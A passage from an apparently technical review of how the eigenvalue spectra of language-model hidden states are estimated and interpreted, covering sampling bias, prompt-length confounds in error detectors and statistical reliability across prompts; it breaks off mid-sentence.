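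Bartlett and colleagues proved that in a finite number of dimensions, overfitting can be benign even when the eigenvalues fall exponentially, provided a small constant is added to all of them. The number of dimensions must grow faster than the number of examples, n, and the total added variance must be small compared with n, though not exponentially small. Such a spectrum drops steeply and then flattens, so it doesn't follow a power law. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical way for benign overfitting to occur.

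Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the finite case is looser and offer two further arguments. First, they prove that the time gradient descent needs to fit N examples grows as N^α. With 1,000 examples, the time is 1,000 in arbitrary units at α = 1 and 1,000,000 at α = 2. This is a good reason to avoid steep spectra but not to stop at α = 1, because the time keeps falling until α reaches 0. Second, they simulated regression in finitely many dimensions and found the best performance on new data near α = 1. But for α above 1, the error was also high on the training data. Since an exact fit exists in this kind of problem, gradient descent had not yet reached it, so the poor results at high α may reflect slow training more than harmful overfitting.

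How much of this applies to a language model depends on what we do with the hidden states. A regression on 1,024-dimensional hidden states from 15,000 texts has many more examples than dimensions, so it generally can't fit noisy labels exactly, and benign overfitting doesn't arise. A regression on 200 labelled texts could fit them exactly, which is closer to the theorem's setting. Even then, the proof assumes that the data's components along different eigenvectors are independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated. Training the language model itself is not linear regression. Bartlett and colleagues say that their results don't apply directly even to very wide networks that behave almost linearly, and they leave the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

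### Learning speed

Kernel models link a spectrum to learning more directly. A kernel model predicts with a weighted sum of features that stay fixed during training. The target splits into independent patterns, or modes, and gradient descent learns each one at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, so a mode with a tenth of the eigenvalue takes ten times as long to learn. A linear readout trained on frozen hidden states works this way, and its rates are the eigenvalues of the activation covariance.

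This gives a formula for the learning curve. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as j^(-α), and the share of the target in mode j falls as j^(-p), with p above 1. After training time t, the readout has learned the modes up to a rank of about t^(1/α). The remaining error is the part of the target beyond that rank:

error ∝ t^(-(p−1)/α)

With p = 2, the error falls as 1/t if α = 1 and as 1/√t if α = 2, so the model with the flatter spectrum learns faster. But p depends on how well the target lines up with the high-variance directions. If the model with α = 2 has p = 4, its error falls as t^(-1.5), faster than in either of the first two cases. Predicting the curve therefore requires both α and p, and p can't be computed without labels.

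Liu and colleagues develop a related model in *Spectral Lens* to explain why a flatter tail early in training might predict faster progress. Their task is modular arithmetic, or counting around a circle. On a clock face numbered 0 to 11, a sequence with a step of 5 runs 0, 5, 10, 3, and the next number is 8. The natural modes are waves that go around the circle once, twice, three times and so on. Liu and colleagues assume a simplified, linear form of training that treats every position on the circle alike, so each wave is learned independently of the others.

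They then assume that the target's squared amplitude falls with rank as r^(-p), and that the learning rate of wave r is η r^(-q), where η sets the overall speed. In their model each wave has its own direction in the hidden state, and its eigenvalue is the square of the amplitude learned so far:

λ_r ∝ r^(-p) · (1 − e^(−η t r^(−q)))²

At low ranks the waves are already learned, so the exponential is close to zero and the slope is p. At high ranks learning has barely begun, so the bracket is approximately η t r^(-q) and the slope is p + 2q. The bend lies near rank (ηt)^(1/q) and moves to higher ranks as training continues. q can be inferred from the tail exponent, and it determines how much more slowly the later waves are learned than the earlier ones.

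For example, let p = 1 and compare two runs with q = 0.25 and q = 0.5, which have tail exponents of 1.5 and 2. Suppose both have learned the wave at some early rank equally well. The time needed to learn a wave at 100 times that rank is proportional to 100^q, which is 3.2 for the first run and 10 for the second. The run with the flatter tail therefore learns that wave in about a third of the time.

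Comparing η between two runs requires that both have made equal progress on the early waves. If the second run's overall speed is ten times that of the first, it learns the hundredth wave in 10/10 = 1 unit of time, while the first run takes 3.2. The second run then has the steeper tail even though it learns this wave sooner. The comparison also requires the same target and a fit window beyond the bend, so η can be used to rank similar training runs at an early stage, but not finished models from different developers.

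The model shows that a spectrum can contain information that the loss lacks. For example, two waves might each have a target amplitude of 1. One run has learned both to 0.5, and another has learned them to 0.7 and 0.36. The two runs have equal losses, but the eigenvalues are 0.25 and 0.25 in the first and 0.49 and 0.13 in the second.

Liu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on the task. About a fifth of the way through training, ordering the batch sizes by the exponent over ranks 10 to 40 gave exactly the order of their eventual efficiency. This is encouraging because the transformer, unlike the linear model, can change its features during training. But Liu and colleagues describe the toy models as abstractions rather than faithful models of language. We have no list of what English requires comparable to the list of waves a counting task needs, and no reason to expect the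 target strengths and learning rates for English to follow two power laws.

In a second toy model from the same paper, each wave's amplitude is the product of two trainable numbers. Waves that the task uses grow towards their targets, and the others shrink towards zero. If the task used only 10 waves out of 100, successful learning would end with almost all the variance in 10 directions and a steep drop after them. So learning useful features can come with either a flatter or a steeper spectrum, depending on the model and the ranks we fit.

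### What rotation leaves unchanged

The exponent also omits the directions in which activations vary, however good the theory or the fit. If we apply the same rotation to every hidden state, replacing X with XQ for a rotation matrix Q, the covariance changes from Σ to QᵀΣQ. This rotates the eigenvectors but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so α, effective rank and the participation ratio also stay the same.

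Suppose two models each have 1,000 features. Each feature has its own direction, and the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, so both models have α = 1 in every fit window. In model A, the feature with the most variance encodes whether a text is in English or French, and the one with the least encodes whether it is sarcastic. In model B, these two are swapped. If a detector reads each direction with noise of variance 0.01, the variance of the sarcasm signal is a tenth of the noise variance in model A and 100 times the noise variance in model B. A user who wants to detect sarcasm should choose B, but can't tell this from the spectrum because it is the same for both models.

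The spectrum doesn't show which features a model uses, either, because it is computed only from the hidden states at one layer. Randomizing the weights of all later layers would ruin the model's output but leave α at that layer unchanged.

Liu and colleagues' equations for the counting task hold for any set of perpendicular directions, so one cannot identify the waves from the eigenvalues alone. To follow feature learning in their transformer, they measured the share of the hidden states' wave energy that lay in the waves relevant to the task, which requires knowing those waves in advance. Ghosh and colleagues found the same limit in vision models, where α tracked performance less well in the earliest layers. They restrict their claim to representations that contain information relevant to the task, but checking whether a representation contains that information requires labelled examples,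 which α was meant to make unnecessary.

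## How does the number of samples change the estimate?

Researchers usually want the population spectrum, meaning the eigenvalues that unlimited text of the same kind would give, but they have only the sample spectrum, computed from N hidden states. On average, the largest sample eigenvalues are too large and the smallest are too small. When N is too small, this can make the sample spectrum slope even if the population spectrum is flat.

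### Flat spectra that look steep

N samples give at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) illustrates this limit with three points. Three points always lie in a plane, so every eigenvalue after the second is zero, however many directions the population responses vary in.

The nonzero eigenvalues are wrong too. Suppose two directions both have variance 1 in the population, and we draw 100 independent Gaussian rows. The larger sample eigenvalue is the variance along whichever direction the sample happens to vary most, and the smaller is the variance along the perpendicular direction. Over repeated draws, they average about 1.13 and 0.87 instead of 1.

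More dimensions make the gap wider. If d directions all have variance 1, and d and N are both large, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory says that the sample eigenvalues fill the range from

(1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))²

If the true spectrum is flat and every true eigenvalue is 1, a sample of 4,000 rows in 1,000 dimensions (d/N = 0.25) has eigenvalues from 0.25 to 2.25, a ninefold decay caused by sampling alone. With 100,000 rows (d/N = 0.01), the range shrinks to 0.81 to 1.21.

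For the 4,000 rows, a regression over ranks 10 to 900 gives an α of about 0.46, and one over ranks 10 to 100 gives about 0.1. The true exponent is 0 in both cases.

### When the population follows a power law

The distortion takes a different form when the population spectrum already slopes. For Gaussian data with well-separated eigenvalues and a large N, a standard approximation for the average of the i-th sample eigenvalue is

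λ_i · (1 + (1/N) Σ_{j≠i} λ_j / (λ_i − λ_j))

The estimate of an eigenvalue is raised by each smaller eigenvalue and lowered by each larger one. For example, if the population eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the estimates from 20 rows average about 4.07 and 0.93. In a power law, the eigenvalue at rank 50 has 49 larger ones lowering its estimate and perhaps a thousand smaller ones raising it, so the net effect depends on α.

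Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, worked out this balance. When α is below 2, the smaller eigenvalues have the stronger effect and the sample eigenvalues are too large, except near the last ranks. When α is 2 or more, the sample eigenvalues are too small. Simulations with exponents of 1.1 and 2.4 showed both patterns.

Kang and colleagues built the theory for neuroscientists, who can record only some of the neurons in a brain region. Its equations also hold with the two sides of the matrix swapped, so that we see all d dimensions of a layer but only N of the possible inputs. With q = d/N, the theory solves

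g(z) = (1/d) Σ_j 1 / (z − λ_j (1 − q + q z g(z)))

for the function g. The density of sample eigenvalues at x is the imaginary part of g just below x in the complex plane, divided by π. The k-th sample eigenvalue is the x that has a fraction k/d of the density above it. Setting every λ_j to 1 recovers the Marchenko–Pastur law.

An approximate solution for a layer with 1,024 dimensions and a true α of 1.2 gives these slopes between the end ranks of two windows:

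| Independent rows | α, ranks 10 to 100 | α, ranks 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| 1,024 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 10,240 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With 256 rows, sampling bends a straight spectrum. The tenth eigenvalue is about 10% too large and the hundredth about 35% too large, which makes the early slope too shallow. The estimated spectrum then has to reach zero by rank 256, which makes the later slope too steep. Someone might mistake this bend for evidence that the model uses its first hundred directions differently from the rest.

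Ten rows per dimension are enough for both of these windows, but not for the last few hundred ranks, where sample eigenvalues remain too small. They would also be too few for a flat population, one whose true eigenvalues are all equal, because sample eigenvalues would still range from 0.47 to 1.73 times the true value.

### Why tokens from one text count for less

All these figures apply to independent rows. Hidden states from the same text are correlated, because each depends on earlier tokens and all share the text's topic, language and style. A row that resembles the previous one adds little information about the population, so the effective N is smaller than the number of tokens.

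A simple model shows how much smaller. Suppose the hidden state's position along some direction is a Gaussian series in which tokens k apart have correlation ρ^k. The variance along that direction is then as uncertain as if we had

N · (1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

independent rows. If ρ is 0.5, 256 tokens are worth about 154. If ρ is 0.9, they are worth about 27. Directions that track the topic probably change more slowly than directions that track the current word, so a layer has no single effective N, and slowly changing directions have the least reliable eigenvalues.

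Pooling many texts improves the estimate less than the same number of independent tokens would, because tokens from the same text are correlated. If 100 texts have 1,000 tokens each, and any two tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.3 along some direction, the effective number of rows for the variance along that direction is 100,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3²), or about 1,100. The part of the covariance that describes differences between text means also has at most 99 nonzero eigenvalues, however long the texts are.

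The rank of the matrix doesn't show how correlated its rows are. Strongly correlated rows can still be linearly independent, so 256 similar tokens normally produce all 255 nonzero eigenvalues. It is safer to keep one hidden state per text, as Li's group did with its 15,000 web texts, or to keep all the tokens but compute error bars by resampling whole texts. Even 15,000 independent rows give a d/N of 0.27 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, which is slightly worse than in the ninefold example above.

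### Correcting a dimension count

The best-tested correction for language models applies to the participation ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that the usual estimate from P inputs and Q recorded neurons follows approximately

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

when all three numbers on the right are large and the rows, like the columns, have similar lengths. In a language model we can read every dimension of the layer, so the 1/Q term drops out. A true participation ratio of 200 would appear as 40 with 50 inputs and as about 141 with 483.

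The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves. Let k(x, y) be the dot product of the hidden states for inputs x and y. Ignoring centring, the participation ratio is the square of the average k(x, x), divided by the average of k(x, y)² over independently drawn pairs. 50 inputs form 2,500 ordered pairs, 50 of which (2%) match an input with itself. If k(x, x) is always 1 and the true ratio is 200, the average k(x, y)² for different inputs is 0.005. The usual formula averages over all the pairs, which gives 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0249 and a ratio of about 40.

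Chun and colleagues average only over distinct inputs. This makes the numerator and denominator unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias. With centring, the method needs at least four inputs, and its running time grows at the same rate as the ordinary calculation's.

In simulated data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues also tested it on a Llama 3 base model, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. They used 483 sentences in each of nine languages and took only the last token of each sentence. As they dropped sentences, the usual estimate fell sharply, while the corrected one barely changed. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the usual estimate was far too low in every layer. It still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and falling again, but it hid finer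 differences between layers.

This test shows that the corrected number is stable, though nobody knows the true value for Llama 3. The correction also assumes that the sentences are independent, so it can't be applied unchanged to the tokens of one text.

The usual estimate is more biased when rows differ in length. The general formula from Chun and colleagues replaces 1/P with 1/(Pψ), where ψ is the squared mean of k(x, x) divided by the mean of k(x, x)². If one row in a hundred is ten times as long as the others, ψ is 0.039, so 483 inputs have the same effect in the formula as about 19 inputs with rows of equal length.

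The correction improves the dimension count but doesn't give an exponent. For steep spectra, the count also carries little information about the tail. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) notes that when α is above 1, such counts approach a small constant as the number of dimensions grows. At α = 2, for example, the participation ratio is still 2.5 with a million dimensions. It depends almost entirely on the first few eigenvalues, which sampling usually distorts least.

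### Correcting an exponent

Correcting α generally requires an assumption about the shape of the spectrum. Kang and colleagues assume a single power law, predict the sample eigenvalues for different values of α, and choose the value that best matches the data. Their explicit formula holds only when q is small, here meaning many more rows than dimensions. Their method would fit a single exponent even to a spectrum with a real bend, so they suggest allowing a broken power law, with one slope for the early ranks and another for the later ones.

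Neuroscientists also have to deal with noise, because a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. The mouse experiments behind the 1/n finding used cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA) to remove this noise. The experimenters showed each picture twice, found the main directions of variation, and measured how responses along those directions covaried between the two showings. Noise that is independent between showings averages out of this covariance. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes the result as an unbiased estimate of the variance due to the stimulus.

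Pospisil and Pillow dispute that cvPCA gives the right eigenvalues. Its directions come from responses that contain both signal and noise, so the first direction may not be the one along which the signal varies most. If the signal and noise vary most along different directions, cvPCA converges to the wrong values even with unlimited data. It also can't estimate more eigenvalues than there are pictures. In simulations matched to the seven mouse recordings, cvPCA underestimated α, and the error was larger when the signal and noise directions were unrelated.

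Their alternative method first estimates the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on over the whole population spectrum, which can be done without bias even when there are fewer pictures than neurons. It then finds the power law, or broken power law, that best reproduces these averages. It recovered the correct exponent in the matched simulations.

A single power law fitted the real recordings poorly. Pospisil and Pillow found an exponent of about 0.5 for roughly the first ten eigenvalues and 1.2 for the rest, while cvPCA gave an average of 1.01. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, keeps this broken power law. If it is right, the exponent of 1 that prompted much of the interest in α does not describe either part of the spectrum.

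The reanalysis also shows that a dimension count and a tail exponent can lead to opposite conclusions about dimensionality. The participation ratio was 1.68 times the value for a power law with α = 1, which suggests a higher-dimensional code. But 357 directions held 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under α = 1. The spectrum's shallow start raised the participation ratio, and its steep tail lowered the number of directions needed.

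The original form of cvPCA doesn't help with a language model, because a second pass over the same text has no new noise to cancel. We could instead split the texts, find the directions in one half, and measure the variance along them in the other. If the population variance is 1 in every direction, this correctly gives about 1 for each.

When the population spectrum slopes, the split has the opposite bias to the sample spectrum. The held-out variance along the estimated top k directions is too low on average, because no k directions can hold more of the population variance than the true top k. The sum of the top k sample eigenvalues is too high on average. The true total therefore lies between the averages of these two estimates, though the true exponent may not lie between the fitted exponents.

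*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* applied a related method to brain scans, counting only variance that carried over to held-out data. It reports a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank. The error bars show how much the spectrum varied between splits of the data, so they are little help in detecting any bias common to all the splits.

### Checking convergence

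The simplest check is to compute α from a quarter of the texts, then half, then all of them, and see whether it has stopped changing. Under the approximation above, the bias at a fixed rank and large N is proportional to 1/N, so doubling the data should halve it. If α moves from 1.16 to 1.18 when we double the number of texts, a reasonable guess for unlimited data is 1.20. This extrapolation can correct both exponents and dimension counts, but only once N is large enough for the 1/N rule to hold.

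Jiang and colleagues report that in their digit networks, the choice of images made a negligible difference to the exponent when they used at least 2,000, and they used 3,000. That threshold applies to layers of 200 units and a fit to the first ten ranks. Keeping the same ratio of ten inputs per dimension would take about 41,000 inputs for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and fitting later ranks may take more.

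Agreement between random subsets of the same size is also weaker evidence than a flat convergence curve. Two separate draws of 4,000 rows from the flat population above would agree closely on the wrong exponent, since both would give an α of about 0.46 over ranks 10 to 900.

Paquette and colleagues note that estimating a covariance matrix with an error that is small compared with its largest eigenvalue takes a number of rows proportional to d when the data have light tails, but to d log d in some heavy-tailed cases. For 4,096 dimensions, the logarithm adds a factor of about 8. Even an error this small can exceed the smaller eigenvalues. If λ_j = 1/j, an error of 1% of the largest eigenvalue is five times the 500th.

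In brain recordings, the number of neurons also affects the estimate. The power law in macaque visual cortex persisted when the researchers used only some of the pictures, but *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* warns that the exponent may not have converged with 166 neurons.

With the same number of samples, a wider model's spectrum can look steeper only because the model is wider. With 4,096 independent rows, a flat population gives sample eigenvalues from 0.25 to 2.25 in a model with 1,024 dimensions, and from 0 to 4 in one with 4,096. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) addresses a similar problem in weight matrices by cutting each one into submatrices with the same ratio of height to width and averaging their spectra. For activations, we can keep d/N the same by giving the wider model four times as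 many texts. Both exponents may still be biased, but a flat population would then give the same false slope in each model, provided the fit windows cover the same fractions of the ranks.

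## How do the length and choice of prompts change the estimate?

A spectrum computed from a single text depends on the text's length in tokens, so two texts can get different exponents only because one is longer. The subject, language and format of the prompts also affect the estimate. Running the same few prompts many times makes an average look precise but adds little information about how the model behaves on other prompts.

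### What length does to the spectrum of one text

A text cannot have more nonzero eigenvalues than tokens, so the maximum for any count of directions rises with length. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) count the singular values that lie within a fixed factor of the largest. They propose using this count to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. But they acknowledge that long or varied texts could also raise the count, and recommend breaking results down by length.

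Prompt length also affects estimates well below the ceiling. If a layer's eigenvalues follow a power law with α = 1 over 1,000 dimensions, the true participation ratio is 34. The approximate formula of Chun and colleagues gives an estimate of about 18 from 40 independent tokens and about 31 from 400. Correlation between neighbouring tokens would usually widen the gap between the estimate and the true value. A short text also changes the fitted exponent, because it bends the sample spectrum.

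Two related papers, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) and *Layer by Layer* (2025), tested how a prompt's length and content affect the entropy of its spectrum in the open model Pythia-410M. This entropy is closely related to effective rank. Longer strings of random tokens had higher entropy, and some growth remained after normalising for length. Replacing randomly chosen tokens in 1,000 Wikipedia prompts with one repeated token sharply reduced entropy in the middle layers.

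Repetition makes it hard to correct for length by padding. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compared short prompts that led Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer truthfully about 20 geographical facts with longer prompts that led it to lie. The score, which was the share of the summed singular values outside the top eight, averaged 0.160 for honest prompts and 0.238 for lie prompts. Padding the honest prompts with a repeated "Note:" to match the lie prompts' length raised their score to 0.179, which closed about a quarter of the gap. Ordinary text of the same length would probably have raised it further, since repetition tends to lower such scores.

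### How length enters error detectors

Researchers usually judge an error detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If wrong answers tend to be longer, any score that rises with length will have a high AUROC, even if it has no other connection to correctness.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) identifies three ways that length, measured as the number of tokens n, affects spectral detection scores. The first is through hidden states. The detector LLM-Check averages the logarithms of the covariance eigenvalues, and its centring step makes this average vary with log(n − 1). EigenTrack, another detector, compares the spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law, whose edges depend on the ratio of dimensions to tokens.

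Length also affects the estimate through attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on itself and earlier tokens. If attention is spread evenly, token i has a weight of 1/i on itself. The average self-weight is then 0.29 in a 10-token text and 0.05 in a 100-token text, although the model spreads attention evenly in both.

The third route, through the model's output probabilities, has the mildest effect. As an answer gets longer, the average uncertainty per token becomes more stable without systematically rising or falling. The maximum uncertainty tends to rise because a longer answer has more chances to include an extreme value.

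Dahlem and colleagues then measured how well length alone separates right from wrong answers in three benchmarks, using 300 examples from each:

| Benchmark | AUROC of answer length alone | Median answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 7 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.74 | 31 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 10 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer in HaluEval and slightly shorter in the other two datasets. A score that only measured length would therefore seem to detect errors in HaluEval and correct answers in MedHallu.

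Dividing a spectral feature by a power of length doesn't reliably remove its dependence on length. Dahlem and colleagues found that one spectral feature in GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.78 with length. After they divided it by √n, the correlation was −0.61, so the feature was still strongly correlated with length, but in the opposite direction.

The same problem arises when models write their own answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on questions from three datasets. Effective rank correlated with answer length at 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral. For EigenScore, which uses the eigenvalues of several sampled answers to the same question, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.89. Effective rank detected errors barely better than token count did, with an average AUROC of 0.678 versus 0.671 for Llama and 0.697 versus 0.693 for Mistral.

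How answers are labelled as right or wrong can add further error. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli et al., 2025) shows that when the score and the label share a bias, AUROC shifts systematically, so collecting more data doesn't remove the error. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with a reference answer, has such a bias. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the usual ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were correct. On one dataset, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.925 for Mistral with ROUGE labels, but 0.678 when another language model judged the answers.

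### Length-controlled AUROC

Dahlem and colleagues remove the effect of length by comparing only answers of similar length. They sort the answers by length and divide them into bins with equal numbers of answers. They use the smallest number of bins for which every bin has at least 25 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, and a rank correlation between score and length below 0.1 in absolute value.

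Within each bin, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from length and keep the residual, the part of the score that the line doesn't predict. They compute an AUROC from the residuals in each bin and take a weighted average:

AUROC_LC = Σ_b w_b · AUROC_b

The weight w_b is bin b's share of all pairs. Suppose one bin has 50 wrong and 50 correct answers, which makes 2,500 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.6. Another has 90 wrong and 10 correct answers, which makes 900 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.8. The length-controlled AUROC is (2,500 × 0.6 + 900 × 0.8) / 3,400, or about 0.65.

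This procedure lowered AUROC by as much as 0.28. LLM-Check's hidden-state features typically lost about 0.09, while the AUROC of output uncertainty hardly changed. The hidden-state features still carried some signal, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.72 in the 7 of 11 combinations of model and benchmark where they were the best method or tied for best. The AUROC of length alone necessarily fell to about 0.5.

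The method works poorly when wrong and correct answers rarely have the same length. In HaluEval, the share of wrong answers ranged from a few per cent in some length quartiles to about 99% in others. A bin with 99 wrong answers and 1 correct one has only 99 pairs, so it gets about 4% of the weight of an evenly split bin of the same size. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from medium-length answers, and the result may not hold for short or long ones. Dahlem and colleagues call HaluEval the most confounded of their benchmarks. Their minimum of 25 pairs does little to exclude lopsided bins, since 25 wrong answers and 1 correct one would meet it.

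Controlling for length can also remove real signal. If a model rambles because it doesn't know the answer, length is a symptom of the error, and controlling for it will understate how well a score that detects the rambling identifies errors. Dahlem and colleagues' reporting method introduces a bias in the other direction. They report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC because they don't assume in advance whether high or low scores indicate errors, so a useless score averages slightly above 0.5.

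Matching examples by length is a simpler alternative, but it can discard most of the data. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) wanted to compare a small model's hidden states on reasoning problems and factual questions. Length alone separated the original two datasets with an AUROC of 0.994, and pairing prompts of almost equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi then added two more datasets and matched the groups in bins 10 tokens wide, which gave 400 examples and lowered length's AUROC to 0.66. But a classifier that saw only the words in each prompt still separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.99.

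*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) also matched answers by token count. The differences it studied remained, though matching sometimes meant discarding a substantial part of the data.

Researchers can also control length when they collect the hidden states. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) uses only prompt tokens, so the length of a model's answer cannot affect the result, though prompts still differ in length. Researchers can instead take the same number of tokens from every text, but that number has to be large enough for a usable spectrum. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found spectral estimates noisy below about 25 tokens, and the median answer length in each of the three benchmarks is close to or well below that limit.

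### Within a prompt or across prompts

The spectrum within a prompt can differ greatly from the spectrum across prompts. Suppose each of 100 texts varies equally along ten directions, no two texts share a direction, and all the texts have the same mean. The participation ratio is then 10 within each text but 1,000 for the pooled tokens. Either ratio can change without a change in the other.

Averaging the exponents of many prompts also differs from fitting one exponent to their average spectrum. Suppose the jth eigenvalue is 1/j for half the prompts and 1/j² for the other half, along the same directions in the same order. The average exponent is 1.5. The average spectrum is (1/j + 1/j²)/2, and its exponent between ranks 10 and 100 is 1.04, because the shallower spectra hold nearly all the variance at those ranks. A paper that reports "the exponent over 100 prompts" should specify which calculation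 it used.

Taking one vector per prompt keeps prompt length from affecting the number of rows, but it makes format more important. If every prompt ends with the same word, such as "Answer:", the last-token vectors all describe the model's state at that word. Otherwise, the spectrum also includes variation due to the final word itself.

### Domain, language and format

Liu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a spectrum can stay stable across samples. They had trained some models on one split of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and others on another, so they checked whether the change of data would distort their comparisons. They computed covariance spectra from 1,024 passages of 1,024 tokens from each split, and the curves nearly overlapped. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the spectra, which ranges from 0 for identical spectra to a maximum of 1, was 0.000431,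 well below the variation between training runs.

If both spectra were exact power laws with α near 1.2 over 768 dimensions, a divergence this small would mean that their α values differed by only about 0.03. But the divergence gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Ranks 100 to 200, where Liu and colleagues fit the exponent for their smallest models, hold only about 6% of the variance in such a spectrum, so a difference of about 1 in the slope over those ranks alone could produce the same divergence. The overlap of the plotted curves is therefore better evidence about the tail than the divergence. Both splits also come from the same source, so the test doesn't show how the spectrum would change with code, mathematics or dialogue.

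Comparisons between domains have mixed results, and most concern statistics other than α. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) studied models in which each attention head keeps a running matrix that summarises the text so far. The same heads had high-rank matrices on Wikipedia text, code and mathematical papers, although the values in the matrices changed considerably. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) found that the standard deviation of hidden states differed between datasets in areas such as mathematics, medicine and law, especially in deeper layers. This doesn't imply that α differed, because α doesn't depend on overall scale.

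Changing the prompts can reverse the direction of an effect. Dahlem and colleagues computed conductance, a measure of how freely attention connects different parts of a text, in Pythia-160M. Wrong answers had conductance 2.6 standard deviations lower than correct ones in HaluEval, but 0.3 standard deviations higher in MedHallu. Even within a benchmark, the direction was the same in every length bin for only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. A threshold chosen on one set of prompts could therefore classify answers worse than chance on another.

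Apparent differences between languages may come from small samples. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) estimated a different exponent, which describes how the influence of earlier text fades with distance. In transcripts of TED talks, it was 0.75 for Turkish (12 talks, 95% interval 0.37 to 1.02) and 1.31 for French (31 talks, 1.02 to 1.57). English, German and Russian, with 60 talks each, gave 0.97, 1.03 and 1.02. Changing the unit of measurement from perplexity to log-probability raised the average over all the collections from 1.04 to 1.18 but preserved their order. Comparisons within the study therefore still hold, though its exponents may not be comparable with those from other studies.

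Prompt format also matters, even when the questions and models stay the same. When Janiak and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, the average AUROC of effective rank rose from 0.638 to 0.678 for Llama and from 0.612 to 0.697 for Mistral. The examples showed the models what form an answer should take and probably also changed the length of their answers.

### Why prompts are a random sample

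Researchers rarely care about the ten prompts they happened to test. They want to know how a model behaves on prompts of that kind, so they should treat the ten as a random sample from a larger population. Statisticians call this modelling the prompt as a random effect:

estimate = overall mean + prompt effect + run effect

The prompt effect is the same every time we use a given prompt, while the run effect changes between runs, for instance because the model samples a different answer.

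Suppose the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the run effects 0.05, and we run each of ten prompts fifteen times. The average of the 150 values has a standard error of

√(0.20²/10 + 0.05²/150) = √(0.0040 + 0.000017) ≈ 0.063

Treating the 150 runs as independent would make the standard error almost four times too small. We would combine the two sources into one standard deviation, √(0.20² + 0.05²) = 0.206, and divide by √150 to get 0.017. This would be correct for 150 different prompts with one run each.

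Running the same 10 prompts more times barely helps, because even infinitely many runs would leave a standard error of 0.20/√10, or 0.063, the same as with 150 runs. Twenty prompts with one run each would lower it to 0.046.

Underestimating the standard error can make two models with the same true mean look different. If researchers tested each model on its own ten prompts, as above, and used the smaller standard error, they would find a "significant" difference at the 5% level about 60% of the time.

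Results can be consistent across runs of one prompt and still change when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had language models choose the 20 most important genes from the same data using two similarly worded prompts. The choices were very stable across runs of each prompt, but for some models the two prompts' lists shared few genes. The prompts also differed slightly in emphasis, so wording may not explain all of the difference.

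Larger models don't reliably avoid this sensitivity. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten models on five benchmarks with five versions of each prompt. The correlation between model size and the spread across versions ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, depending on the benchmark. These two studies measured answers rather than spectra, but the same design would work for an exponent. The prompts could follow *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), which rewrote a standard prompt for each dataset in 20 ways, ten formal and ten conversational, while trying to keep the meaning the same.

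### Measuring reliability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the things we want to tell apart. In the example of ten prompts, the share due to prompts is

0.20² / (0.20² + 0.05²) = 0.94

A single run is therefore enough to tell most prompts apart, and further runs of the same prompt add little information. With fifteen runs per prompt, the 150 runs are equivalent to 150 / (1 + 14 × 0.94), or about 10.6, independent observations.

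An ICC is informative only if we know what varied. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models to predict the survey answers of 340 people, ten times each with the same prompt. The ICC across runs ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. These values measure how consistent a model's predictions are when the prompt is repeated, not whether they are correct or whether another prompt would give the same ones.

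To judge whether an exponent can tell models apart, we should instead compare the variation between models with the variation between prompts. Suppose true differences between models have a standard deviation of 0.10, the prompt shifts every model's exponent by a shared amount with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the remaining variation is 0.05. If each model gets a different prompt, the ICC is

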